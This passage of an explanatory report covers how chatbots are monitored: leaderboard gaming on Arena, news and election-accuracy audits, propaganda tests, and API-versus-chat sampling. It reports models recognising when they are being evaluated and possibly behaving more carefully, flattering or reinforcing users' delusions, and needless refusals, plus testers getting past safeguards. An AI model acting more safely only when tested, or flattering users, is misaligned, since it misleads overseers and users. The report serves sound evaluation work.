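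Arena replied that the margins of error for the two copies overlapped, so their scores were not meaningfully different. That is correct, but readers of a ranking mostly look at the order, and the identical copies were four places apart. Arena also argued that the advantage from luck disappears as new votes arrive after release. It estimated that a company that tested 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark scores as provisional until enough new votes had come in.

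Testing many versions also teaches a company what Arena's voters like, and new votes can't correct for that advantage. Arena defends this, saying a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Whether it is right depends on how closely the voters' preferences match what makes a chatbot useful. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an automated grader instead of human votes. This does limit what the result shows about Arena, although ArenaHard's rankings closely follow Arena's.

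Llama 4 had already shown how far a ranked model could differ from the released one. In April 2025 an "experimental" version ranked second, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users noticed that the public version lacked the long, lively, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". The ordinary version ranked much lower when Meta submitted it, The Decoder reports.

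Both sides of this dispute had an interest in the outcome. Most of Singh's team worked at Cohere, which competes in the ranking, and they began investigating after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Arena needs people to trust its scores, but it publishes much of its voting data, which allowed outsiders to do the analysis.

Arena has since tightened its rules. By April 2026 it required companies to confirm in writing that a model tested before release was identical to the one they intended to release, and said it would remove any that differed. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unscrupulous company could still raise its model's rank through strategic votes, through prompts that suit the model, or by entering irrelevant models that change the comparisons. The paper also proposes safeguards against each method.

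### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently in a test without anyone at the company planning it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations. The models could tell them apart much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change a model's answer, but a model that is more careful when it recognises one will look safer than it is.

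A language model can learn from its training data to tell tests from ordinary use, so a monitor who finds that a model behaves differently in tests shouldn't assume that the company intended it. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, by contrast, engineers wrote software to detect a laboratory test and reduce the car's emissions while it lasted. The practical problem is much the same, because the rate measured in tests differs from the rate in ordinary use.

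Monitors who ask everyday questions are probably harder to detect than people who test for dangerous behaviour. A question about a voter registration deadline can look just like one from a real voter, whereas an elaborate invented crisis often looks invented. Monitors can still give themselves away if they send an everyday question in identical words every morning.

### When did producers respond?

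Producers changed most when a finding was specifically about them. The best evidence comes from the Italian experiment, in which Mattozzi and colleagues tested whether a fact check of one MP also affected others in the same party, and found no sign that it did. The other MPs could see that Pagella Politica was checking politicians' statements, but it hadn't named them. A report on one chatbot may therefore not make the rest of the industry more careful. This also suggests that a monitor should publish results for each product rather than rely on an industry average, because no company has to answer for an average.

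The producer also has to be able to fix the fault. A cashier can ask for identification, and Megvii could improve its software's performance on darker-skinned women, but the developer of COMPAS faced two standards that it couldn't fully meet at the same time. Companies can fix some chatbot faults, such as giving the wrong date for an election. Complaints that a chatbot leans to the left or the right may be more like the COMPAS case, because a company can satisfy one definition of balance and still fail another.

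Most of the producers who improved also faced people who could punish them for doing badly. The legislators could lose voters, the games retailers faced politicians threatening a law, and IBM and Microsoft could lose business customers to competitors. The 50:50 teams faced no outside threat, but they had volunteered. Few people choose a chatbot for its accuracy on the news, so a monitor may have more effect if it aims its findings at the schools, employers and newspapers that buy chatbots in bulk.

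The evidence that expecting a repeat test changes behavior is weaker. Games retailers knew the FTC would be back, but so did the cinemas that made no progress between 2003 and 2008. Repeating a test is still worthwhile because it reveals when an improvement has worn off. The risk is that producers prepare for the test, as television stations did for the sweeps. The FTC's shoppers avoided much of this problem because cashiers couldn't tell which teenagers worked for the government. Chatbot monitors can try to do the same by announcing that they will test again, but keeping some of their questions secret and changing them regularly.

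## What do today's chatbot monitors do, and what have they found?

Regular public monitoring of chatbots began only about two and a half years ago. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has tested ten chatbots on false claims since the summer of 2024. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers the first year of those tests. Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) collected chatbots' answers to voters' questions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), by IFPG's founder, Gardner, gives the results up to October. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a single test that NPR, the American public radio network, ran with NewsGuard. The table compares these efforts with the broadcasters' study,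 Full Fact's daily questions and AI Watchman.

| Monitor | Questions | Products | Answers | How often | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 30 core questions about the news | 4 chatbots | 2,709 | Once, after an earlier BBC round | 271 journalists |
| NewsGuard | 3 prompts on each of 10 false claims | 10 chatbots | 300 a round | Monthly | NewsGuard's analysts |
| Full Fact | 22 questions, from simple facts to voter ID | Several chatbots' models | About 1,500 per model in ten weeks | Daily | Fact-checkers and data scientists |
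| AI Watchman (Dai and colleagues) | 3,121 passages to repeat | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek | 3,121 per model a round | About every two weeks | Nobody grades accuracy; the system tracks refusals |
| IFPG (Gardner) | Popular Google searches about 63 close races | 7 chatbots and search tools | 151,872 by late October | Repeatedly until Election Day | Dewey Digital, a consultancy |
| NPR and NewsGuard | 2 questions on each of 15 false stories | 6 chatbots, plus search engines | 180 from chatbots | Once | NPR's journalists |

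### Questions about the news

The broadcasters chose questions that their audiences had asked, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" and "Where is Elon Musk from?". In May and June 2025, they put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which most people probably use. Journalists then rated each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context. They also checked whether the answer presented opinion as fact or attributed views to the broadcaster that it hadn't expressed.

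They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers, and at least a minor one in 81 percent. Sourcing was the most common problem, and was significant in 31 percent of answers, compared with 20 percent for accuracy. When Radio France asked whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a satirical radio programme as serious reporting and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the quoted material.

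Gemini had a significant problem in 76 percent of its answers, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other three chatbots. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34 percent. The prompts may also have elicited sourcing faults, because each began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few ordinary users include such an instruction, and it may lead a chatbot to use a poor source when there is no good one.

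The BBC had published a test of the same four chatbots in February 2025, so it could compare its own results over time. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent. The chatbots probably improved, but it is uncertain by how much, because the team had chosen new questions to suit several countries and had switched to the free versions. Results depend heavily on which questions are asked. In the EBU's figures, which here exclude sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had significant problems, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The BBC also had at most 120 answers, from 30 core questions put to four chatbots, so the margin of error is wide.

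Full Fact's daily questions are mostly about British public life. Its fact-checkers score the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and what they call civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy. Full Fact describes the results of the first ten weeks as mixed. The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main falsehood behind the most sensitive civic questions. But some presented old figures as current, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

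Several models also described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. An answer that gives England's rule is correct for most people in Britain, so the mistake is easy to miss. An international study asking the same question in 18 countries would be unlikely to catch it, but Full Fact could because its staff know that the rules differ and had written a benchmark answer for each question.

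### Claims already known to be false

NewsGuard tests chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. For each claim, its analysts write a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request for help spreading it. In August 2025, the ten chatbots it tested repeated false claims in 35 percent of their answers, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

NewsGuard correctly reported that chatbots' rate of false answers nearly doubled between August 2024 and August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero, and the share they answered without repeating the falsehood rose from 51 to 65 percent. Someone who thinks a refusal does no harm will conclude that the chatbots got worse, while someone who wanted the claim explained could reasonably conclude that they got better.

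NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. Chatbots that had declined to discuss recent events could now look them up, and sometimes found sites that Russian operations had set up to mislead chatbots. This explanation is plausible, but the companies also replaced the underlying models during the year, and comparing two dates can't separate the two causes.

NewsGuard published the results for a year without naming the chatbots, then first named them in September 2025 (NewsGuard, 2025). Claude did best, repeating 10 percent of the false claims, and Inflection's chatbot did worst, at 57 percent. Each chatbot was given 30 prompts, so Claude's score represents three bad answers, and small differences in the ranking mean little. But the gap between the best and the worst is too large to be luck, and it was not visible in the average. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbot companies about an earlier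 audit of Russian propaganda, none replied, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024).

Full Fact's trial, which ran before its daily questions, also started with false claims. Full Fact (2026) listed 39 major errors, many about pictures and videos. ChatGPT, Grok and two versions of Gemini accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. ChatGPT and three versions of Gemini said a video of a September 2025 march showed a different march in May 2026. Deciding whether an image is genuine is a different task from recalling a fact, and a chatbot that is good at one could be bad at the other.

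NPR's test used 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", and all six pointed out that the premise was wrong. Overall, they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time.

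NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it corrected the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. If an answer did only some of these, NPR called it muddled and counted it as a failure. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and included doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph.

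The test also had a baseline, which most chatbot monitors lack. NPR ran the same questions through four search engines and checked whether the first page of results challenged the falsehood at all. By that measure, the chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the story most of the time. Without a baseline, a chatbot's failure rate doesn't show whether people would have done better using a search engine.

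### What chatbots decline to answer

AI Watchman measures only whether a model will discuss a subject. Besides GPT-5's brief refusals on abortion medication, Dai and colleagues found that in August 2025 GPT-4.1 began refusing many more passages about Israel, a change OpenAI hadn't announced. They suggest a connection with the war in Gaza, but only as a lead for journalists and researchers to follow up.

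The system can also confirm a company's own claims. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 would refuse less than its predecessor, and AI Watchman found lower refusal rates for GPT-5 on almost every topic. Such a finding is less newsworthy than an unannounced change, but readers have less reason to trust a monitor that publishes only bad news.

Refusals have become rare in tests of news questions. The broadcasters found only 17 in 3,113 answers, about 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's first round. Chatbots failed to answer questions about voting more often, especially in Spanish. Gardner reports that 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Those figures include technical faults, so the companies' policies may not explain the whole difference.

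Companies also can't always make a chatbot refuse. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that its staff had got past some chatbots' safeguards in covert tests.

### Answers for voters

IFPG took its questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what people type. It hired Dewey Digital to put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9 percent, the error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline or a required step.

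Error rates varied much more between products than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If the sample included the same number of answers from each product, the other four averaged about 7 percent. In one case Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones for a congressional district in Michigan, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the study.

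OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, disputed parts of the findings. Microsoft and Meta gave NPR general statements, and SpaceX, which now owns Grok, didn't reply. NPR had also tested five chatbots itself, and four listed candidates to vote for when pressed.

IFPG's figures warrant caution. The 13.9 percent comes from one month's sample of voting questions, so it is less precise than the project's total of 151,872 answers might suggest. IFPG published these results before its full methodology, which it promised for the final report after the election. Its questions about attacks on candidates concerned Democrats, which may make Republicans suspicious. But anyone, whatever they think of IFPG, can check what Claude said about a registration deadline against the official date.

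Other groups tested chatbots' answers about voting in the same year. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, gave each of six models 400 election prompts tailored to ten states. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026) reports that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late. States United Democracy Center (2026), an American non-profit, examined nearly 1,000 answers from two periods and found that accuracy had improved, but fewer than half of the answers directed voters to their state's official election website.

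### Why do the results seem to conflict?

NPR reported in an August 2026 headline that chatbots had done "surprisingly well" on foreign propaganda. Three months earlier, Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, had reported that 90 percent of their answers about elections were flawed. Both findings can be right, mainly because the two organisations counted different things as failures.

Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts an answer as flawed if it contains a factual error, leans clearly towards one party or cites a foreign state-controlled outlet, so an accurate answer fails if it cites one such outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) gives a narrower figure from the same study, reporting that nearly 36 percent of the election answers had a factual error. ISD's 29 percent is also a broad figure. More than half of those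 answers were incomplete or unclear, and ISD thought that 12 percent of all answers could seriously mislead a voter.

Some results that sound contradictory are closer than their headlines suggest. The chatbots NPR tested debunked about 75 percent of the false stories. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, whose headline said false information had nearly doubled, chatbots avoided the falsehood 65 percent of the time. A somewhat worse result is to be expected, because NewsGuard tested more chatbots and included requests from people trying to spread the claim, which NPR left out. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington told NPR that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did as well with a search engine. Someone who expects a chatbot to work like an encyclopaedia would be less pleased with the same result.

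The length of the answer matters too. NPR cites research at Washington University in St. Louis which found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. If each summary made five such claims and the faults were independent, about 45 percent of summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim. This may partly explain why long answers do badly. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a review of 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots found basic errors at rates as high as 48 percent.

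Some questions are harder for a chatbot that relies on the web. It can often find a fact check of a prominent propaganda story, but a registration deadline may appear on several pages, some left over from the last election, and the chatbot has to choose the current one. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that chatbots make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This may help explain why Claude came first in NewsGuard's 2025 ranking but last on IFPG's voting questions in 2026, though it is only a guess, because the model had also changed in between. That possibility is still a good reason not to treat either result as a general ranking of accuracy.

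Monitors test different products even when the names match. NewsGuard's staff typed NPR's questions into chatbots with web access, while Full Fact's trial and AI Watchman used the API. Google's AI Overview did well in NPR's test and Bing's summaries did badly, but neither result is about Gemini or Copilot. The broadcasters tested the free chatbots of mid-2025, and the companies have since replaced those models, so the 45 percent figure is a poor estimate for December 2026.

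Most of the American results also apply only to English. Stanford HAI found that chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for questions about news in other languages, and did noticeably worse in Hindi. A good result in English may not hold for someone who asks in Hindi, or for the Spanish-speaking voters in IFPG's study.

### Has any company changed its product?

The clearest evidence comes from NPR's test. NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, and those questions no longer produce a summary. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers had provided useful context, but also said some had already been updated.

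These changes are real, but they may be very narrow. Bing's users no longer see those false summaries, but they don't get correct ones either. A similar question about a different false story might still produce a bad summary. Google doesn't seem to have said why its answers changed. The cause could have been NPR, or new pages that had appeared on the web since July.

Full Fact's trial raises the same problem. Full Fact listed only seven chatbot errors after publishing its fact checks, and six of them repeated earlier mistakes. As with Grok's answer about Mamdani, the chatbots may simply have found the fact checks online. That still benefits users and suggests that fact-checkers can improve chatbots' answers without the companies' help. But it doesn't show that any company improved how its chatbot handles new false claims.

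The improvement from 51 to 37 percent in the BBC's tests followed a widely reported study, after which OpenAI said it was working with publishers on more accurate citations. But all the large companies were releasing better models and search tools during those months, and would have done so without the BBC. The EBU complains in its report that the companies had not made these errors a priority. NewsGuard's first year is some evidence against a strong effect from monitoring, because the rate of false claims rose while it was publishing monthly audits. However, NewsGuard hadn't yet named the chatbots, so the companies had less reason to worry.

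Companies also have their own reasons to improve answers about voting. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) compares the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, which include directing people to reliable election information. Monitors that only ask chatbots questions can't detect some of this work, such as the watermarks for generated images described in OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). If chatbots gave better answers about voting in 2026 than in 2025, outside monitoring may have contributed, but so may fear of a scandal, newer models or better search.

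IFPG found a large change that is just as hard to explain. Over its whole project, the chatbots cited social media slightly more often than campaign websites, but in October they cited campaign websites about two and a half times as often as all social media combined. Citations of Instagram fell most. Gardner does not give a cause. The companies may have decided to rely less on social media before the election, or the social networks may have made their posts harder for chatbots to read.

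A monitor could test whether its reports have an effect by borrowing a method from experiments on fact-checking politicians. After a test, it would pick half of the failed questions at random, send only those to the company, and ask the chatbot all the failed questions again a month later. If both halves improved equally, the report probably wasn't the reason, unless it had led the company to fix the underlying fault. If only the reported half improved, the company probably corrected those answers and little else.

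## How do you sample a product that answers everyone differently?

Researchers who study television can draw programmes at random from a published schedule. Outsiders have no list of the questions people ask chatbots, and two people who ask the same question may get different answers. A monitor therefore has to decide where to ask its questions, whose account to use, what to ask and how many times. Any of these choices can change the headline finding.

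### The API or the chat interface?

The API is much easier for a monitor to use than the chat interface, where someone has to type each question or run software that imitates a person using a browser. But it is a good substitute only if it gives much the same answers.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, checked this for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They took questions from nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as general knowledge, arithmetic, social bias and flattery. Their software sent each question to a fresh browser window and to the API within seconds of each other, so the model was unlikely to change between the two. They asked every question five times.

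All seven systems scored higher through the API than in the chat interface, by an average of 3.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. They were also less consistent in the chat interface, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.9 percent through the API.

The gap between API and chat interface scores varied too much for a monitor to correct for it by subtracting about three points every time. One benchmark gives a chatbot opposite versions of a personal quarrel and checks whether it sides with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse on it in the chat interface than through the API. On the social bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant through the API, by 92.8 to 91.5 percent, but lost in the chat interface, by 90.8 to 93.9 percent. The API and chat interface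 rankings agreed well on a benchmark where the systems' scores were far apart, and hardly at all on one where all the scores were within about four points of each other. A monitor can probably use the API to find that one chatbot is much worse than another, but the API is a poor way to rank chatbots with similar scores.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the chat interface by adding versions of the companies' system prompts that had circulated publicly, and by varying the settings for randomness and for how much the model reasons before answering. The system prompts made the API about as inconsistent as the chat interface, but the typical gap in accuracy between the two, in either direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. This is a reason to be cautious about AI Watchman's imitation of ChatGPT, which combines the results of a GPT model with those of OpenAI's separate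 moderation filter.

Some of the gap in this comparison may come from different models, because the companies don't reveal exactly which version of a model answers in the chat interface. The researchers also turned off web search where they could, and asked Gemini not to use it. The gap may be larger for questions about the news, where the answer depends on which pages the chatbot finds.

In longer conversations the API can be even more misleading. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people with delusions or conspiracy theories. They tried 14 opening messages on two versions of ChatGPT, through both the API and the chat interface, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. On a measure that included flattery and reinforcing delusions, ChatGPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the API. It suggested outside help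 40 times as often in the chat interface as through the API. ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the chat interface, but the difference was smaller. Anyone who tested only the API would have overestimated how much ChatGPT improved between the two versions.

Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from October 2025 with August results from SpiralBench, an earlier project that used the same opening messages. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. By October, the good outweighed the bad by a similar factor, although the model's name in the API hadn't changed. ChatGPT-4o gave much the same results in both months, so a difference in method probably doesn't explain the reversal. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model it served under that name.

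Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, found that even a large gap between API and app results can be hard to interpret. Their attempts to make ChatGPT produce harmful content succeeded in 62 percent of runs through the API and 38 percent in the app. But the app mostly used a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a more powerful one, so they couldn't tell whether the lower rate came from the app's filters or the different models. That matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to require filters, but little to parents, since 38 percent is closer to what their children would meet either way.

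A monitor of released products should therefore base its main figures on answers from the chat interface. It can still use the cheaper API for volume, for example by sending 2,000 questions a week through the API and putting 200 of them to the chat interface as well. If the two sets of answers begin to diverge, the monitor will know not to rely on those from the API.

### Whose account?

The broadcasters tested the free versions with default settings and started a new chat for every question. Wang and colleagues used paid accounts. Both choices are reasonable, but a company may give paying customers a different model, so results from one type of account may not hold for the other.

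Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their websites. According to the EBU and BBC, they lifted the blocks while they collected the answers, so that they could see how chatbots treat their journalism. Someone who asked the same question a month later may have received an answer written without those pages. The study could therefore have made the chatbots look better informed than they usually were.

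NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversations among the reasons why someone who repeats NewsGuard's tests may get different results. This is a fair defence of the company's findings. A monitor should also record these details alongside every answer, because otherwise nobody can tell which of them explains a difference.

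No monitor can test every kind of user. Two subscription tiers, three languages and three kinds of conversation history already make 18 combinations, and a thousand answers for each would mean 18,000 answers per chatbot. It is more practical to use one standard account for the main results and run small experiments that change one detail at a time. Economists study hiring discrimination this way, by sending employers applications that differ only in the applicant's name. A monitor could set up two accounts, one with a stored memory that the user is a conservative churchgoer and the other with a stored memory that the user is a progressive atheist, then ask both the same 200 questions about abortion law. Any consistent difference between the two sets of answers would probably come from what is stored in memory.

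The effect of language is worth testing separately. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English. In Russian and Chinese, the chatbots repeated a falsehood or failed to respond more than half the time. NPR, whose own test was in English, describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government when asked in Chinese.

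To compare languages fairly, a monitor has to keep the subject the same. Dai and colleagues machine-translated their English Wikipedia passages into Chinese because Chinese Wikipedia's articles on those subjects differ. In each language, DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the passages on politically sensitive Chinese topics, though it tended to refuse different topics in Chinese than in English. But a translated question may not be one that a Chinese speaker would ask. A monitor that wants to know what chatbots tell Spanish-speaking voters should also collect questions from Spanish speakers, even though the answers are harder to compare with those in English.

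### Simulated users and donated conversations

Single questions can't show how a chatbot behaves in a long conversation. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often over 20 turns, but ChatGPT-4o did so mostly near the beginning and ChatGPT-5 mostly near the end. A tester who stopped after five turns would have concluded that ChatGPT-4o suggested help more often. The later suggestions may matter more to a person whose delusion is getting worse.

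Kirgis and colleagues used another language model, Kimi K2, to play the troubled user, and research assistants copied its messages into ChatGPT. A simulated user doesn't get tired, can start again with the same opening, and puts no real person at risk. But two conversations with the same opening soon diverge, because each message depends on the previous reply. The researchers also hadn't checked Kimi K2's behaviour against real conversations. In one exchange, the simulated user reported calling a crisis line, riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital, apparently while still chatting. ChatGPT-5 went along with the story, which may be a fault, but few real patients would have put it in that situation. Simulated users are therefore most useful for comparing chatbots under the same conditions, and give only weak evidence of how often real users meet a problem.

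Data donation, in which people give researchers copies of their own conversations, provides more realistic material. The WildChat project collected about a million conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share what they wrote. But it ran on Hugging Face, a website popular with AI developers, who aren't typical users. People may also avoid sensitive subjects when they know researchers will read the conversation, and monitors often most want to study those subjects. Metaxa and Engler complain that such collections have been isolated and temporary, so they can't show how answers change over the years.

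Donated conversations are also poor evidence for comparing chatbots, because each chatbot's users ask about different things. If the donors who use Claude mostly ask about programming and those who use Gemini mostly ask about health, the chatbots' error rates can differ even if both are equally accurate on any given subject. The conversations are more useful for finding out what people ask and how they word it, and a monitor can then put those questions to every chatbot.

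To measure the effect of personalisation, a monitor could recruit a panel of volunteers, much as Nielsen recruited households. Suppose 500 people put the same ten questions to their own chatbots on the same day, while the monitor asks them from new accounts. The difference between the two sets of answers would show how much personalisation matters for people like the volunteers. More people might agree to share ten answers than months of private chats. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research that made a similar comparison and found that identical prompts could get different answers in real users' ChatGPT and Gemini sessions than from the bare model.

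### Everyday questions and hard questions

The broadcasters started with the news questions their audiences searched for most and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had published on, regardless of difficulty. Because 22 organisations had to coordinate, they chose the questions well in advance. This left out many fast-moving stories, which chatbots tend to handle badly. The study's findings therefore apply to prominent stories that many newsrooms have covered, and the error rate for breaking news was probably higher.

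Critics say two of NewsGuard's three kinds of prompt provoke errors. One is a question based on the assumption that a false claim is true, and the other is a request for help spreading the claim, sometimes worded to get around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard replies that using these prompts is "a feature, not a bug", because real users include people with fixed opinions and people who want to spread lies.

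NewsGuard's average gives equal weight to each of its three kinds of prompt. People do use all three, as NewsGuard says, but outsiders don't know how common each is. If a chatbot repeats false claims in 20 percent of answers to neutral questions, 30 percent of answers to loaded ones and 55 percent of answers to propagandists, its average is 35 percent. But if 80 percent of the people who ask about such claims ask neutral questions, 19 percent ask loaded ones and 1 percent are propagandists, the chatbot repeats false claims in about 22 percent of its answers to them. A monitor can avoid this problem by publishing a separate result for each kind of prompt.

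Tests like NewsGuard's resemble crash tests, which compare how well cars protect their passengers but don't estimate how often cars crash. NewsGuard's findings similarly support claims about how chatbots respond when someone asks about a falsehood that is going around. The headline of a press release from NewsGuard (2025) made a broader claim, that AI models "Spread Falsehoods in the News 35% of the Time". The text underneath gave the necessary condition, that the questions concerned controversial news topics.

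Hard questions also expose more errors in the same number of answers. If a chatbot gets 1 percent of everyday questions wrong, 300 answers will contain about three errors, too few to reveal any pattern. Rare questions still matter in a product this large. Google was probably right when it complained that the questions in NPR's propaganda test were rare, but at a billion prompts a day, a one-in-a-million question would be asked a thousand times.

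A good monitor would use both everyday and hard questions and keep the results separate, because a combined score would not describe any group of users. Everyday questions show how reliable a chatbot is for most people, provided the sample resembles what they ask. Hard questions show how chatbots fail and which ones are least likely to fail.

### How many answers are enough?

NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* bases each chatbot's monthly score on only 30 answers. Euronews (2025) reports that in August 2025, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot each repeated a false claim in 12 of 30 answers, or 40 percent.

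If the answers were independent of one another, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share of false answers and *n* is the number of answers. With *p* = 0.4 and *n* = 30, this gives 17.5 percentage points either way. ChatGPT's underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 22 to 58 percent.

The real margin is probably wider, because the answers aren't independent. A chatbot that repeats a fake story when someone asks about it neutrally will probably repeat it when someone assumes it is true. The correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers about the same claim are no more alike than answers about different claims, and 1 if they are always the same. With *m* answers per claim, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). If there are three answers per claim and ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the margin grows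 by a factor of √2, to about 25 points.

Copilot's score was about 35 percent, so ChatGPT's 40 percent is no evidence that ChatGPT was worse. Perplexity, however, repeated no false claims in 2024 but repeated them in nearly half of its answers a year later, according to Euronews. The small number of answers can't explain a difference that large, although NewsGuard had also changed the claims.

When it first named the chatbots, NewsGuard said that a year of audits had made its data on each company robust enough to draw conclusions. Twelve months of results would give about 360 answers per chatbot and cut the margin of error to about 5 points, or 7 assuming the same correlation between answers about one claim. But the scores that Euronews reported were for August alone. A twelve-month average would have ranked the chatbots more reliably, though it would have combined several versions of each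 one.

The broadcasters collected far more answers, between 675 and 681 for each chatbot. They found significant problems with accuracy in 20 percent of ChatGPT's answers. The margin of error is 3 points if the answers are independent. However, each of the 30 questions appears about 23 times, in different broadcasters' versions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of even 0.1, the margin rises to about 5 points.

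Comparisons between chatbots in the same study are somewhat safer than this suggests, because all four received the same questions and an unusually hard one probably hurt them all. Gemini had significant accuracy problems in 14 percent of its answers, the lowest share of the four, but its poor sourcing gave it by far the worst overall result. Someone who read only the overall figure could have concluded that Gemini got the most facts wrong.

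To detect changes over time, a monitor needs more answers than most people would expect. Suppose a chatbot's error rate rises from 20 to 25 percent, so that a quarter more of its answers are wrong than before. Researchers usually want at most a 5 percent chance of reporting a change when there was none, and at least an 80 percent chance of noticing a real one. The number of independent answers needed in each round is then

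(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / (0.25 − 0.20)²

or about 1,090. With only 30 answers in each round, the error rate would have to rise from 20 to about 53 percent before a monitor had the same chance of noticing. Detecting a rise half as large, from 20 to 22.5 percent, takes about 4,200 answers a round.

These calculations also assume that the monitor picked its questions at random from all the questions it wants to describe. NewsGuard picks claims it considers significant, and the broadcasters picked stories they had covered. A larger sample chosen the same way would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct for how the questions were selected.

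### Why ask the same question twenty times?

Metaxa and Engler advise monitors to repeat each prompt 15 to 25 times, based on their preliminary research. AI Watchman normally sends each question only once a round. This can miss things, as its investigation of refusals about abortion in September 2025 shows.

After the refusals appeared, Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several passages another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" all 100 times. It refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the request less explicitly the other 12. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated passage included for comparison. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although AI Watchman's regular rounds had recorded no refusal of that passage. At that rate, testing a passage only once has a one-in-four chance of missing the refusal.

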